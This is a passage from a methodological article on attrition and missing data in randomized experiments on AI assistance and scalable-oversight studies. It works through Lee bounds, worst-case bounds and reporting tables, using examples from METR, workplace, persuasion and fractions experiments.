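Other losses came after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the no-AI tasks that turn out to be hardest, the remaining ones take less time on average, and AI appears to save less time than it does. According to TFD, METR seems to adjust for how long developers expected each task to take. That helps with tasks that looked long from the start, but not with those that proved unexpectedly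 difficult.

The change from +19% to −18% is also hard to interpret as a trend. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the experiments. METR thinks this contributed to the selection, though less than developers' rising expectations of AI did. Only ten of the original 16 developers returned. METR has published both datasets, so anyone can recalculate the first result for those ten alone.

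In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first experiment also reported holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The original estimate of a 19% slowdown may therefore have left out some of the work where AI helped most.

### METR's new designs

METR listed several ways to reduce the problem, including running shorter and more intensive experiments, paying developers more, and giving everyone the same task. It also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

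METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task approach. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. The researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

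This design removes two of the main causes of selection, because nobody has to work without AI and nobody chooses the task. But it measures only the difference between two models, not how much either one adds to what people achieve alone.

### A workplace experiment with many missing documents

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of helping office workers use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The researchers, who all work for Microsoft, randomly assigned pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap, 388 people in total, to a treatment or a control group. Both groups had Copilot throughout.

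In the first task, each pair wrote a plan for adopting AI in their department. Treatment pairs had to discuss the plan aloud in a video call and then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript, while control pairs worked however they liked. In the second task, each person wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company. The treatment group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner" before this task, while the control group had ordinary software training.

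Many people left before the end of the day or did not submit a second document in time. A language model graded the submitted documents.

| Second task | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 194 | 194 |
| Produced no document | 71 (36.6%) | 107 (55.2%) |
| Produced a document | 123 | 87 |
| Documents with a perfect score | 76 (61.8%) | 67 (77.0%) |

Among the documents that exist, those from the treatment group were 15.2 percentage points more likely to get a perfect score. The researchers chose this outcome only after seeing that 68% of all documents had a perfect score. Their planned outcome, the average score, did not differ significantly between the groups.

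The training may not have caused the extra losses. The treatment group had just done the more demanding version of the first task, and Farach and colleagues suggest that fatigue or frustration from it may have carried over. Whatever the cause, the 87 people who produced a document after the new training may have been unusually able or motivated.

### Worst-case bounds

The simplest way to bound the effect is to assume first that none of the unwritten documents would have been perfect, and then that all of them would have been. The share of perfect documents could then range from 67/194 (34.5%) to 174/194 (89.7%) in the treatment group, and from 76/194 (39.2%) to 147/194 (75.8%) in the control group.

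The lowest possible effect combines the treatment group's minimum with the control group's maximum, and the highest combines the opposite extremes. The effect therefore lies between −41 and +51 percentage points. For any outcome that runs from 0 to 1, the distance between these bounds is the sum of the two missing shares:

0.552 + 0.366 = 0.92.

The width would be zero if no data were missing. It would be 2 if everyone were missing from both groups, because the bounds would then cover every possible effect from −1 to +1. Here the data rule out only the more extreme half of the possibilities. These bounds are useful because they require no assumption about why people left.

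### Lee bounds

Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee published in 2009, are narrower because they add an assumption called monotonicity, which is that treatment moves retention in only one direction. Here the assumption is that everyone who produced a document in the treatment group would also have produced one in the control group.

If the assumption holds, all 87 documents in the treatment group come from the always-retained subgroup, the people who would have produced a document in either group. The control group's 123 documents come from people like these and from others who would have produced nothing under treatment. Since the groups started with equal numbers, there should be about 36 of these others, or 29.3% of the 123. The rounded retention rates of 63% and 45% give 18/63, or 28.6%.

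Nobody can tell which 36 documents are the extra ones, so the method calculates the difference between the groups for both extremes. If all 36 are perfect, removing them leaves 40 perfect documents out of 87 (46.0%), and the treatment group's 77.0% is 31 percentage points higher. If all 36 are imperfect, removing them leaves 76 perfect documents out of 87 (87.4%), and the treatment group is 10 percentage points lower. Farach and colleagues report these differences as bounds of −0.10 to +0.31.

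| How the analysis handles missing documents | Effect on perfect scores, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | +15 |
| Worst-case bounds | −41 to +51 |
| Lee bounds | −10 to +31 |
| Counts them as failures | −5 |

The bottom row instead counts a missing document as a failure, which suits a manager who cares only about how many employees end up with an excellent document. By that measure the treatment group did slightly worse, with 67 successes compared with 76, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This calculation needs no bounds because everyone has a known outcome. An oversight experiment can use it too, if a judgment that never arrives is as useless to the developer as a wrong one.

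Lee bounds can also support a result. In the first task, 93 of 97 control pairs produced a plan, compared with 71 of 97 treatment pairs, and the treatment pairs scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale. Trimming 22 of the 93 control plans gives bounds on the difference of −7.01 to −3.34. The confidence intervals around those bounds are also below zero, so missing plans are unlikely to explain the lower scores. For the average score on the second task, on a 20-point scale, the bounds run from −1.58 to +1.90, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

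### What the bounds leave out

The one-direction assumption is questionable in this experiment because all control sessions took place in the morning and all treatment sessions in the afternoon. A participant with a morning meeting might have finished only if assigned to the treatment group, while one who had to leave early might have finished only if assigned to the control group.

If ten of the 87 people in the treatment group would have produced nothing in the control group, each group has only 77 always-retained members. Researchers would then have to trim 10 documents from the treatment group and 46 from the control group, which would widen the bounds to −25 and +48 points. A fairly small violation of the assumption can remove much of the precision that Lee bounds gain over worst-case bounds.

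Bounds also correct only for missing results. If people write worse plans in the afternoon, the treatment group's plans would have been worse even if nobody had left. Farach and colleagues argue that tiredness could explain the whole difference in the first task only if its effect were about three times the largest found in earlier research. They acknowledge that other differences between the sessions, such as technical problems, could have contributed.

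*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports an experiment in which 91 of 840 people quit after random assignment. For one of its main comparisons, the Lee bounds ran from +0.05 to +0.43. The confidence interval, which also allows for sampling error, ran from −0.28 to +0.76. Uneven dropout alone could not have reversed the result, but dropout and sampling error together could have.

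Researchers can sometimes narrow Lee bounds by trimming separately within groups of similar people. This was impossible in the misinformation experiment because 86 of the 91 people who quit had returned the study on Prolific, which hides the demographic details of people who do so. Researchers who ask their own background questions before assignment would still have that information.

Instead of computing bounds, researchers can fill in a plausible value for everyone who left. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people quit during a debunking conversation with an AI, 3 quit during an irrelevant conversation, and none of those who read a list of information quit. The main analysis kept the people who quit and counted their beliefs as unchanged. The paper also reports Lee bounds, as does *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based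 dialogue* (2026).

Oversight researchers who collect an unaided answer first could use it in place of a missing final answer. This assumes that help would not have changed the answers of people who quit, which understates the benefit of help if it would have improved their answers and overstates it if it would have misled them.

### Losing access to AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on whether people do worse on their own after using AI. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 available. Everyone then had three more to solve without AI. People who had lost access to AI solved 57% of these and skipped more of them than people who had never had it, who solved 74%.

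Liu, Christian and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group could solve three problems by copying answers. The exclusions removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the control group, so people who could not do fractions stayed in the AI group but not in the control group. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

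The paper does not report Lee bounds for this experiment, but the published figures allow an estimate. The AI group retained 96.9% of its members and the control group 73.6%. Equalizing these rates would require trimming about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group. The average and spread of the scores imply that roughly a fifth to a third of the AI group solved none of the three final problems. Trimming the 44 lowest scorers would therefore raise the group's average from 57% to between 72% and 76%, about the same as the control group's 74%.

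The exclusions alone could have produced the entire difference. The one-direction assumption is also more plausible here than in the workplace experiment, because access to correct answers is unlikely to make anyone fail the test.

### Counts that do not add up

For the second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers replaced this test with three easy problems that everyone solved alone before learning which group they were in. Exclusions were nearly equal, at 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. People who had lost access to AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group (p = 0.019), so the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The problems were not identical, but a smaller gap would be expected if the earlier exclusions had exaggerated the effect.

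As a further check, Liu, Christian and colleagues kept only people who had solved all three easy problems. The numbers they give for this analysis are inconsistent.

| Group | Assigned | Removed | Left, by subtraction | Left, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 349 | 207 | 142 | 143 |
| Control | 318 | 173 | 145 | 140 |

The error is probably minor. In this analysis, people in the AI group solved 78% of the final problems and people in the control group solved 85% (p = 0.03). If the paper wrongly left five control participants out of its averages, and those five had solved none of the problems, the control group's average would fall to 82%. The gap would be about half as large and probably no longer significant. If the five had scored like the rest of their group, the average would stay at 85%.

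Based on the stated removals, the stricter rule removed 59% of the AI group and 54% of the control group. Since participants solved the easy problems before the groups' experiences differed, AI cannot have caused this difference. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. The rule mainly changes the estimand, because the result now describes people who are good at fractions.

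### Dropping the lowest scorers

The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. After exclusions, the 85 people in the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly, and the 83 in the control group answered 89% correctly. To test whether uneven losses could explain the gap, the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, leaving 83 people in each group. The AI group's average rose to 78%, still significantly lower than the control group's (p = 0.018).

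Like Lee trimming, this test removed the most extreme scores in the direction that weakens the finding. But it equalized the number of people retained in each group, whereas Lee's method equalizes the share. The control group kept 85.6% of its original 97 members and the AI group kept 81.7% of its original 104, so Lee's method would trim about four people from the control group.

If all four had perfect scores, removing them would lower the control group's average from 89% to about 88.5% and leave a gap of about 12 points. The researchers instead trimmed the AI group's lowest scorers, which was the wrong group for Lee bounds, and this reduced the gap to 11 points, slightly more than the correct test would have. Trimming the AI group's lowest scorers would have been correct in the first experiment, where it would have mattered much more.

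None of these tests covers people who quit. In all three experiments, everyone counted in the stated group sizes but missing from the final samples was excluded, so the stated sizes may include only people who finished. The AI groups had 644 members in total and the control groups had 578. If each person had an equal chance of being assigned to either group, a gap this large would occur about 6% of the time. Chance could reasonably explain the gap, but more people may also have quit in the control groups, where they had to do fractions alone.

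### Unassisted groups in oversight experiments

Researchers who compare oversight with and without AI help have to persuade some participants to work without it, which may be getting harder. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied widely and the result relied on an AI model's estimates of people's salaries. The respondents may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR warns that randomized trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

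Participants assigned to work without AI may use it anyway, even if they stay in the study. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments on how much AI improves human performance. Because so many everyday tools now include AI, researchers struggle to define what a control group may use and to keep its members from using more.

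How attrition affects an oversight experiment depends on when people drop out. If those who rely on AI never sign up, the groups remain comparable, but the results apply to people who are comfortable working alone. These people may be better than average without help and so gain less from it. If people sign up but quit when they learn they won't have an assistant, the comparison between groups becomes biased. The direction of the bias depends on whether weak judges or busy experts leave.

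Lee bounds show how much of this loss a result can withstand. Suppose each person makes one judgment, everyone with the assistant finishes, and a share a of their judgments are correct. Among the unassisted people who finish, a share u are correct, and a share t of the unassisted group quits. The harshest trimming removes correct judgments from the assisted group until its retention matches, which leaves an accuracy of

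(a − t) / (1 − t).

Setting this equal to u shows that the apparent gain could disappear once

t = (a − u) / (1 − u).

If accuracy is 75% with the assistant and 60% without, the gain could disappear once 37.5% of the unassisted group has quit. If accuracy with the assistant is only 65%, a loss of 12.5% is enough. These figures don't account for sampling error, so the true thresholds are lower. Researchers who expect a small benefit therefore need to keep almost everyone in the unassisted group.

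A study can avoid a separate unassisted group by having every judge answer alone first and then again with help, as Carro and colleagues did. Nobody has to work without help for the whole study, but judges who know that help is coming may try less hard the first time.

The first sandwiching experiment used the opposite order, which is riskier. If losing access to AI lowers people's performance, the participants' unassisted scores were too low, which made the assistant look more useful than it was. Correcting for a drop of 13 points, as in the reading experiment, would reduce the gain from 18 to 5 points on the exam questions and from 28 to 15 on the reading questions. The drop may well have been smaller, because these participants earned an hourly wage for a much longer job. The experiment could have measured the drop by starting half of the participants without the assistant.

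Researchers can also compare two kinds of AI help, as METR did in its pilot and as experiments on debate and consultancy already do. Everyone then gets some help, which removes one reason to quit, but researchers cannot learn from such an experiment whether either kind is better than none. To find that out, they still need people who will work without AI, and they may have to pay them more than the others. Unequal pay could affect how hard people try, so it would be safer to offer everyone the higher rate before assigning them to groups.

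## Reporting and analysis practices that make a claim checkable

Readers can work out how far missing data could have changed a result only if researchers publish counts of what is missing. Liu, Christian and colleagues gave enough figures to show that uneven exclusions might explain a 17-point difference in fraction scores. Rahman and colleagues discarded incomplete and very short sessions without saying how many, so readers can't check whether exclusions might explain their results. Most of the practices that prevent such gaps take little effort, but several have to be in place before the first participant starts.

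### Before anyone joins a group

Researchers should first write down the estimand, including how they will count missing judgments, because that choice can decide the result. In the earlier example of raters who skip hard items, a useless assistant seemed to lower accuracy by 5 points or raise it by 11, depending on how the researchers scored the skipped items.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a result in terms of its population, task, comparison, outcome and period. For a debate experiment, the population might be paid adults who pass a reading test. The estimand would be the effect of assigning them to debate instead of consultancy on the share of ten questions they judge correctly, with a missing judgment counted as half right. Writing this down takes about an hour and keeps researchers from presenting the result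 as a measure of human oversight ability in general.

Screening people before assignment keeps the comparison fair even when it removes most of them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why conversations with AI models weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Of the 2,082 people who started its second experiment, 903 remained in the analysis. Only 26 of the others left after the treatment had begun. The researchers had already removed the rest for reasons such as using a phone, on which the chat did not display reliably, or not believing in a conspiracy theory.

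The researchers had to recruit more than twice as many people as they could use, and their result describes a narrower population. They had asked about age, education and politics at the start, so they could compare the final sample with everyone who had answered those questions. No characteristic differed by more than 0.18 standard deviations.

Preregistered exclusion rules need exact thresholds. A plan to remove "inattentive participants" would allow a reading-speed cutoff like the one in the 2026 debate experiment, but a plan to remove anyone who fails a particular question would not. When something unexpected happens, researchers can still add a rule if they label it as unplanned. Costello and colleagues list their planned and unplanned exclusions separately. One unplanned rule removed 88 people who had said before assignment that the AI's summary of their belief was inaccurate, so it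 could not have affected one group more than another.

Preregistering a biased exclusion rule does not remove the bias. If the debate group has to pass a harder comprehension check than the consultancy group, the same people will fail it whether or not the check was preregistered.

### Recording who leaves and where

The study software should record every question it shows to each judge and whether the judge answered, skipped, ran out of time or quit. Lo and colleagues created attritevis, a free package for the statistics program R, to display such records. Its main chart shows how many people left at each question, in the order the questions appeared. Each group has its own line, and a vertical line marks the start of the treatment.

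Another chart gives each participant a row and each question a column, with gaps for missing answers. In an invented example, the treatment group is missing 20.3% of its data and the control group 10.2%. Unlike a table of total attrition, the chart shows that the answers of participants 50 to 125 in the treatment group all stop at the same point, which suggests a technical fault.

In a debate study, the treatment may start to affect who stays earlier than researchers think. If the instructions for the debate group mention an hour of reading, some people will leave because of the reading before they see a debate.

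Oversight experiments often show each judge the questions in a different order, so readers need one chart by position to see fatigue and another by question to see which questions people avoid.

Recording this takes little effort, but obtaining it from a survey company may take negotiation. Lo and colleagues say that companies such as YouGov typically hand over only completed responses, and they advise researchers to agree in advance to receive at least basic information about everyone who started. They also recommend running a pilot and asking participants about it afterwards, because fixing a frustrating question is easier than correcting for the people who quit because of it.

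### Comparing attrition rates and baseline traits

After collecting data, researchers commonly use two tests for attrition bias. *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2022) reviewed 96 experiments from economics journals, in which average attrition was 15%. Among the 77 that had lost at least 1% of participants, 79% compared attrition rates between groups, and 61% compared the groups' baseline traits after attrition.

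The earlier examples with strong and weak judges showed that a comparison can be fair or biased whether or not attrition rates are equal. Ghanem and colleagues show that equal rates guarantee a fair comparison only under further assumptions, including that the treatment affects attrition in only one direction, which Lee bounds also require.

Comparing baseline traits is more informative, especially if researchers include the people who left. Ghanem and colleagues show this with Progresa, a Mexican program that paid poor families if their children attended school. The table shows the share of children enrolled in school before the program began.

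| | Program group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Children with follow-up data | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| Children without follow-up data | 61.5% | 60.5% |

The values in each row are nearly equal across the groups, so there is no sign that attrition made the comparison unfair. The program's estimated effect, a 4.6-point increase in enrollment, is therefore credible for children like those in the top row. But the rows differ greatly, so the estimate may not hold for all the children in the study. For adult employment, all four shares were between 46% and 49%, and the researchers found no evidence against extending that result to everyone.

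In an oversight experiment, the natural baseline is each judge's unaided accuracy on a few questions answered before assignment. Measuring it takes some time and requires questions that do not reveal the answers to later ones.

Even so, passing the test is not proof, because judges with the same unaided accuracy may differ in their patience with long transcripts.

Testing many baseline traits separately makes a false alarm more likely. About three-quarters of the experiments that compared baseline traits did this, testing an average of 17 without correcting for the number of tests. If 17 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 58%. Ghanem and colleagues recommend choosing a few relevant traits in advance.

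### Analyzing everyone who was assigned

The main analysis should keep all participants in the groups the researchers assigned them to, even if they skimmed the debate or secretly used a chatbot. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It preserves the benefit of random assignment but lowers the measured effect. If debate adds 10 points for people who read it and 10% of the debate group don't, the measured gain is 9 points.

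Researchers can estimate the effect on readers by dividing the diluted gain by the share who read the debate, so 9 / 0.9 gives 10 points again. This assumes that being assigned to debate has no effect on people who don't read the debate, and that nobody in the other group reads one. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend the diluted figure as the main result and an estimate like this as a secondary one.

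Even if researchers analyze everyone in their assigned group, they still lack the answers of people who quit. Reweighting can help if they measured the relevant traits beforehand. In the earlier example of 200 debate judges, 40 of the 100 weak judges quit, which raised average accuracy from 67.5% to 70.6%. Counting each of the remaining 60 weak judges as 100/60, or about 1.67 people, brings the average back to 67.5%. This works only if the weak judges who quit would have been as accurate as those who stayed. Lo and colleagues therefore suggest combining weights with bounds, which do not depend on a model of who leaves.

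Researchers should also show the results with and without exclusions, which takes only one extra line in a table.

### Three papers on persuasion

Some of the best recent reporting of attrition comes from research on AI persuasion. For their second experiment, Costello and colleagues reported that 5.1% of people quit a conversation about their conspiracy belief, compared with 0.8% of those who received a single AI message and 2.4% of those who had a conversation about an unrelated topic (p = 0.002).

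Software failures recorded in the logs accounted for part of this difference. Eight of the 26 people who quit had received no message from the AI because the first request to the model had failed. When everyone whose first request failed was excluded, the rates were 3.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%, which still differed significantly (p = 0.011).

The conversation about the conspiracy theory reduced belief by about 13 points more than the unrelated one, on a 100-point scale. When the researchers assumed that the people who quit had not changed their minds, the effect was 12.5 points. That assumption is cautious but not the worst case, because a conversation can also strengthen a belief. If all 18 people who quit the conspiracy conversation had become completely certain of their theory, and all five who quit the unrelated one had abandoned theirs, the effect would still be about 9.6 points, assuming they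 all started at the average of about 80.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a brief warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade. Across two experiments, warnings roughly halved the effect of conversations with a persuasive AI. The paper reports the number of people lost at each stage. In the second experiment, attrition after assignment was 7.9% without a warning, 10.3% with a general warning, and 11.6% with a warning that also revealed which side the AI would take. The difference between the first and last figures was not quite significant (p = 0.064), but a test with about 450 people per group has only an even chance of detecting a difference that large.

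The more specific warning reduced attitude change by 3.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 6.93). Equalizing attrition between the groups would require trimming about 4% of the people who stayed in the group without a warning. Attrition could explain the whole effect only if those people's attitudes had moved 87 points further than the rest, which is implausible. But a difference of 2 points would probably make the result statistically insignificant.

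Orchinik and Rand recalculated their combined result without the specific warning, and the reduction changed only from 48% to 46%. This recalculation doesn't address the smaller attrition gap for the general warning. Their first experiment is more reassuring, because the general warning also worked there and only about 1% of each group dropped out.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI models with people such as champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants in its four experiments had a conversation partner but no final result. In two of the experiments, attrition was lower among people who talked to an AI, but Lee bounds on the AI's advantage stayed above zero.

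This result is unsurprising because attrition was low. The main text does not give the rate for each group, but if it was 4% with AI and 7% with champion debaters, equalizing the rates would mean trimming about 3% of the AI conversations. That could change the average on a 100-point scale by at most 3 points, which is less than the AI's 4.6-point advantage over the debaters.

These attrition rates leave out people who never got a partner. Participants assigned to a human had to wait until one was free, and the paper reports that this didn't alter the AI's advantage. An oversight experiment with live human debaters would have the same problem, so its flow table should include a line for judges who left while waiting for a debater.

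The researchers contacted participants again months later, and about two-thirds of those in the first three experiments responded. To measure how much the effects had faded, they recalculated the immediate effects using only the conversations of people who responded. Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points, so a change in who was answering cannot explain the drop.

### What existing standards require

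CONSORT, used by medical journals, is the most established standard for reporting randomized trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contains the current version, a checklist of 30 items. New items cover who is included in each analysis and how the researchers handled missing data. Under a revised item, researchers report the number of people with available data for each outcome, group and time point.

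The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks researchers to report how many people they assigned to each group, how many received the intended treatment, and how many they analyzed. It says that people excluded after assignment are unlikely to be representative of all participants.

There is some evidence that such a checklist helps. A review of 16,604 trials, which Hopewell and colleagues cite, found that journals endorsing CONSORT published more complete information on 25 of 27 items. However, those journals may have been more careful anyway.

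The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapt many of these requirements to experiments that give people access to AI. They call for a flow diagram, preregistered exclusion criteria, the number of exclusions and the reason for each, and results with and without exclusions. They also recommend that researchers collect baseline data before assignment, monitor attrition by group during the study, and decide in advance what limits would make them pause recruitment.

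One weakness is that the guidelines list performance thresholds as acceptable exclusion criteria without requiring researchers to apply them before assignment. In the fractions experiment, such a threshold removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, as the paper acknowledges.

Standards for human baselines, which compare an AI model's score with people's scores, address a narrower problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and the test conditions. A developer could satisfy the first item by counting only the participants who finished.

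Reports often omit information that readers need to check a claim. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Of the 49 that included a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people taking the test. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether people left answers blank because the questions were hard or because they ran out of time.

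None of the 33 guidelines for AI experiments mentions questions that a participant leaves unanswered, and the CONSORT items on missing data are about numbers of participants. A judge who skipped six of ten questions could still count as one participant with available data. Oversight experiments therefore also need counts of judgments that separate questions a judge skipped, probably because they were hard, from questions the judge never saw.

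### Bots, wide bounds and small groups of experts

If the estimand concerns people, automated responses do not belong in the analysis, even under a rule that researchers must analyze everyone they assigned. The safest approach is to remove bots before assignment, as Costello and colleagues tried to do with a CAPTCHA and a short writing task that a language model graded. Such a filter will reject some real people, but because it runs before assignment, it will not reject them more often in one group than in another.

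Removing bots later is riskier because some protocols make them easier to detect. A judge who has to type questions to a consultant leaves more evidence than one who only reads a debate. Researchers can limit the problem by using the same kinds of evidence in every group, such as duplicate accounts, and by having someone who doesn't know which group each participant was in decide whom to remove.

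The complaint that bounds are often too wide to be useful is fair. Lo and colleagues note that they often include zero when attrition is high or the effect is small. But researchers can calculate in advance how much attrition they can afford. If both groups lose the same share of judgments and debate leads by d among the judgments that remain, the worst-case bounds stay above zero only if the missing share is below

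d / (1 + d).

If one group leads another by 10 percentage points in accuracy, missing judgments could erase that lead once about 9% of each group's judgments are missing. If more are missing, researchers can contact a random sample of the people who left and offer them more money to finish. Suppose 40 of 200 judges quit, researchers contact a random 20 of them, and 15 return. Those 15 represent 30 of the 40 who quit, so the share of judges unaccounted for falls from 20% to 5%. This can be expensive, and it assumes that the delay and the higher pay do not change how well people judge.

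Tests for uneven attrition have very little power when the group of experts is small. If three of six doctors quit one group and none of six quit the other, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Researchers can instead describe each loss individually, which is easy with 12 people, as long as the details do not identify anyone. They can also have each expert work under both protocols, so that a departure removes the same person from both sides of the comparison.

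### A minimal reporting table

Suppose 520 people open a study of debate and consultancy. Screening removes 70, another 50 leave before assignment, and the remaining 400 are assigned to a group. Each is supposed to judge ten two-answer questions in random order. A reviewer who doesn't know which group each person was in later excludes ten people for using a chatbot.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
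| People assigned | 200 | 200 |
| Quit before the first question | 4 | 2 |
| Quit partway through | 16 | 8 |
| Finished | 180 | 190 |
| Excluded after finishing | 5 | 5 |
| Unaided accuracy of those who finished | 58% | 57% |
| Unaided accuracy of those who quit | 50% | 56% |
| Judgments assigned | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Never shown because the judge had quit | 120 | 60 |
| Skipped or timed out | 100 | 40 |
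| Answered | 1,780 | 1,900 |
| Answered by people later excluded | 50 | 50 |
| Skips of the most-skipped question | 41 of 188 | 16 of 194 |

The results table then shows how much the conclusion depends on the treatment of missing and excluded judgments.

| Judgments counted | Debate | Consultancy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered, with exclusions | 78.3% | 70.5% | +7.8 |
| Answered, without exclusions | 77.5% | 70.0% | +7.5 |
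| All assigned, missing ones half right (planned analysis) | 74.5% | 69.0% | +5.5 (95% confidence interval 2 to 9) |
| All assigned, missing ones wrong | 69.0% | 66.5% | +2.5 |
| Worst-case bounds | 69.0% to 80.0% | 66.5% to 71.5% | −2.5 to +13.5 |

The missing judgments affect the comparison between debate and consultancy, which the exclusions hardly change. Attrition was 10% in the debate group and 5% in the consultancy group. Although that difference is not significant by a standard test (p = 0.06), counting the missing judgments as half right reduces debate's lead by 2 points. Debate would still lead by 3 points if judges had been right on half of the missing debate questions and all of the missing consultancy questions. A single question accounts for 41 of the 100 skipped debate judgments, so reading that debate is the place to start in finding out why judges gave up.
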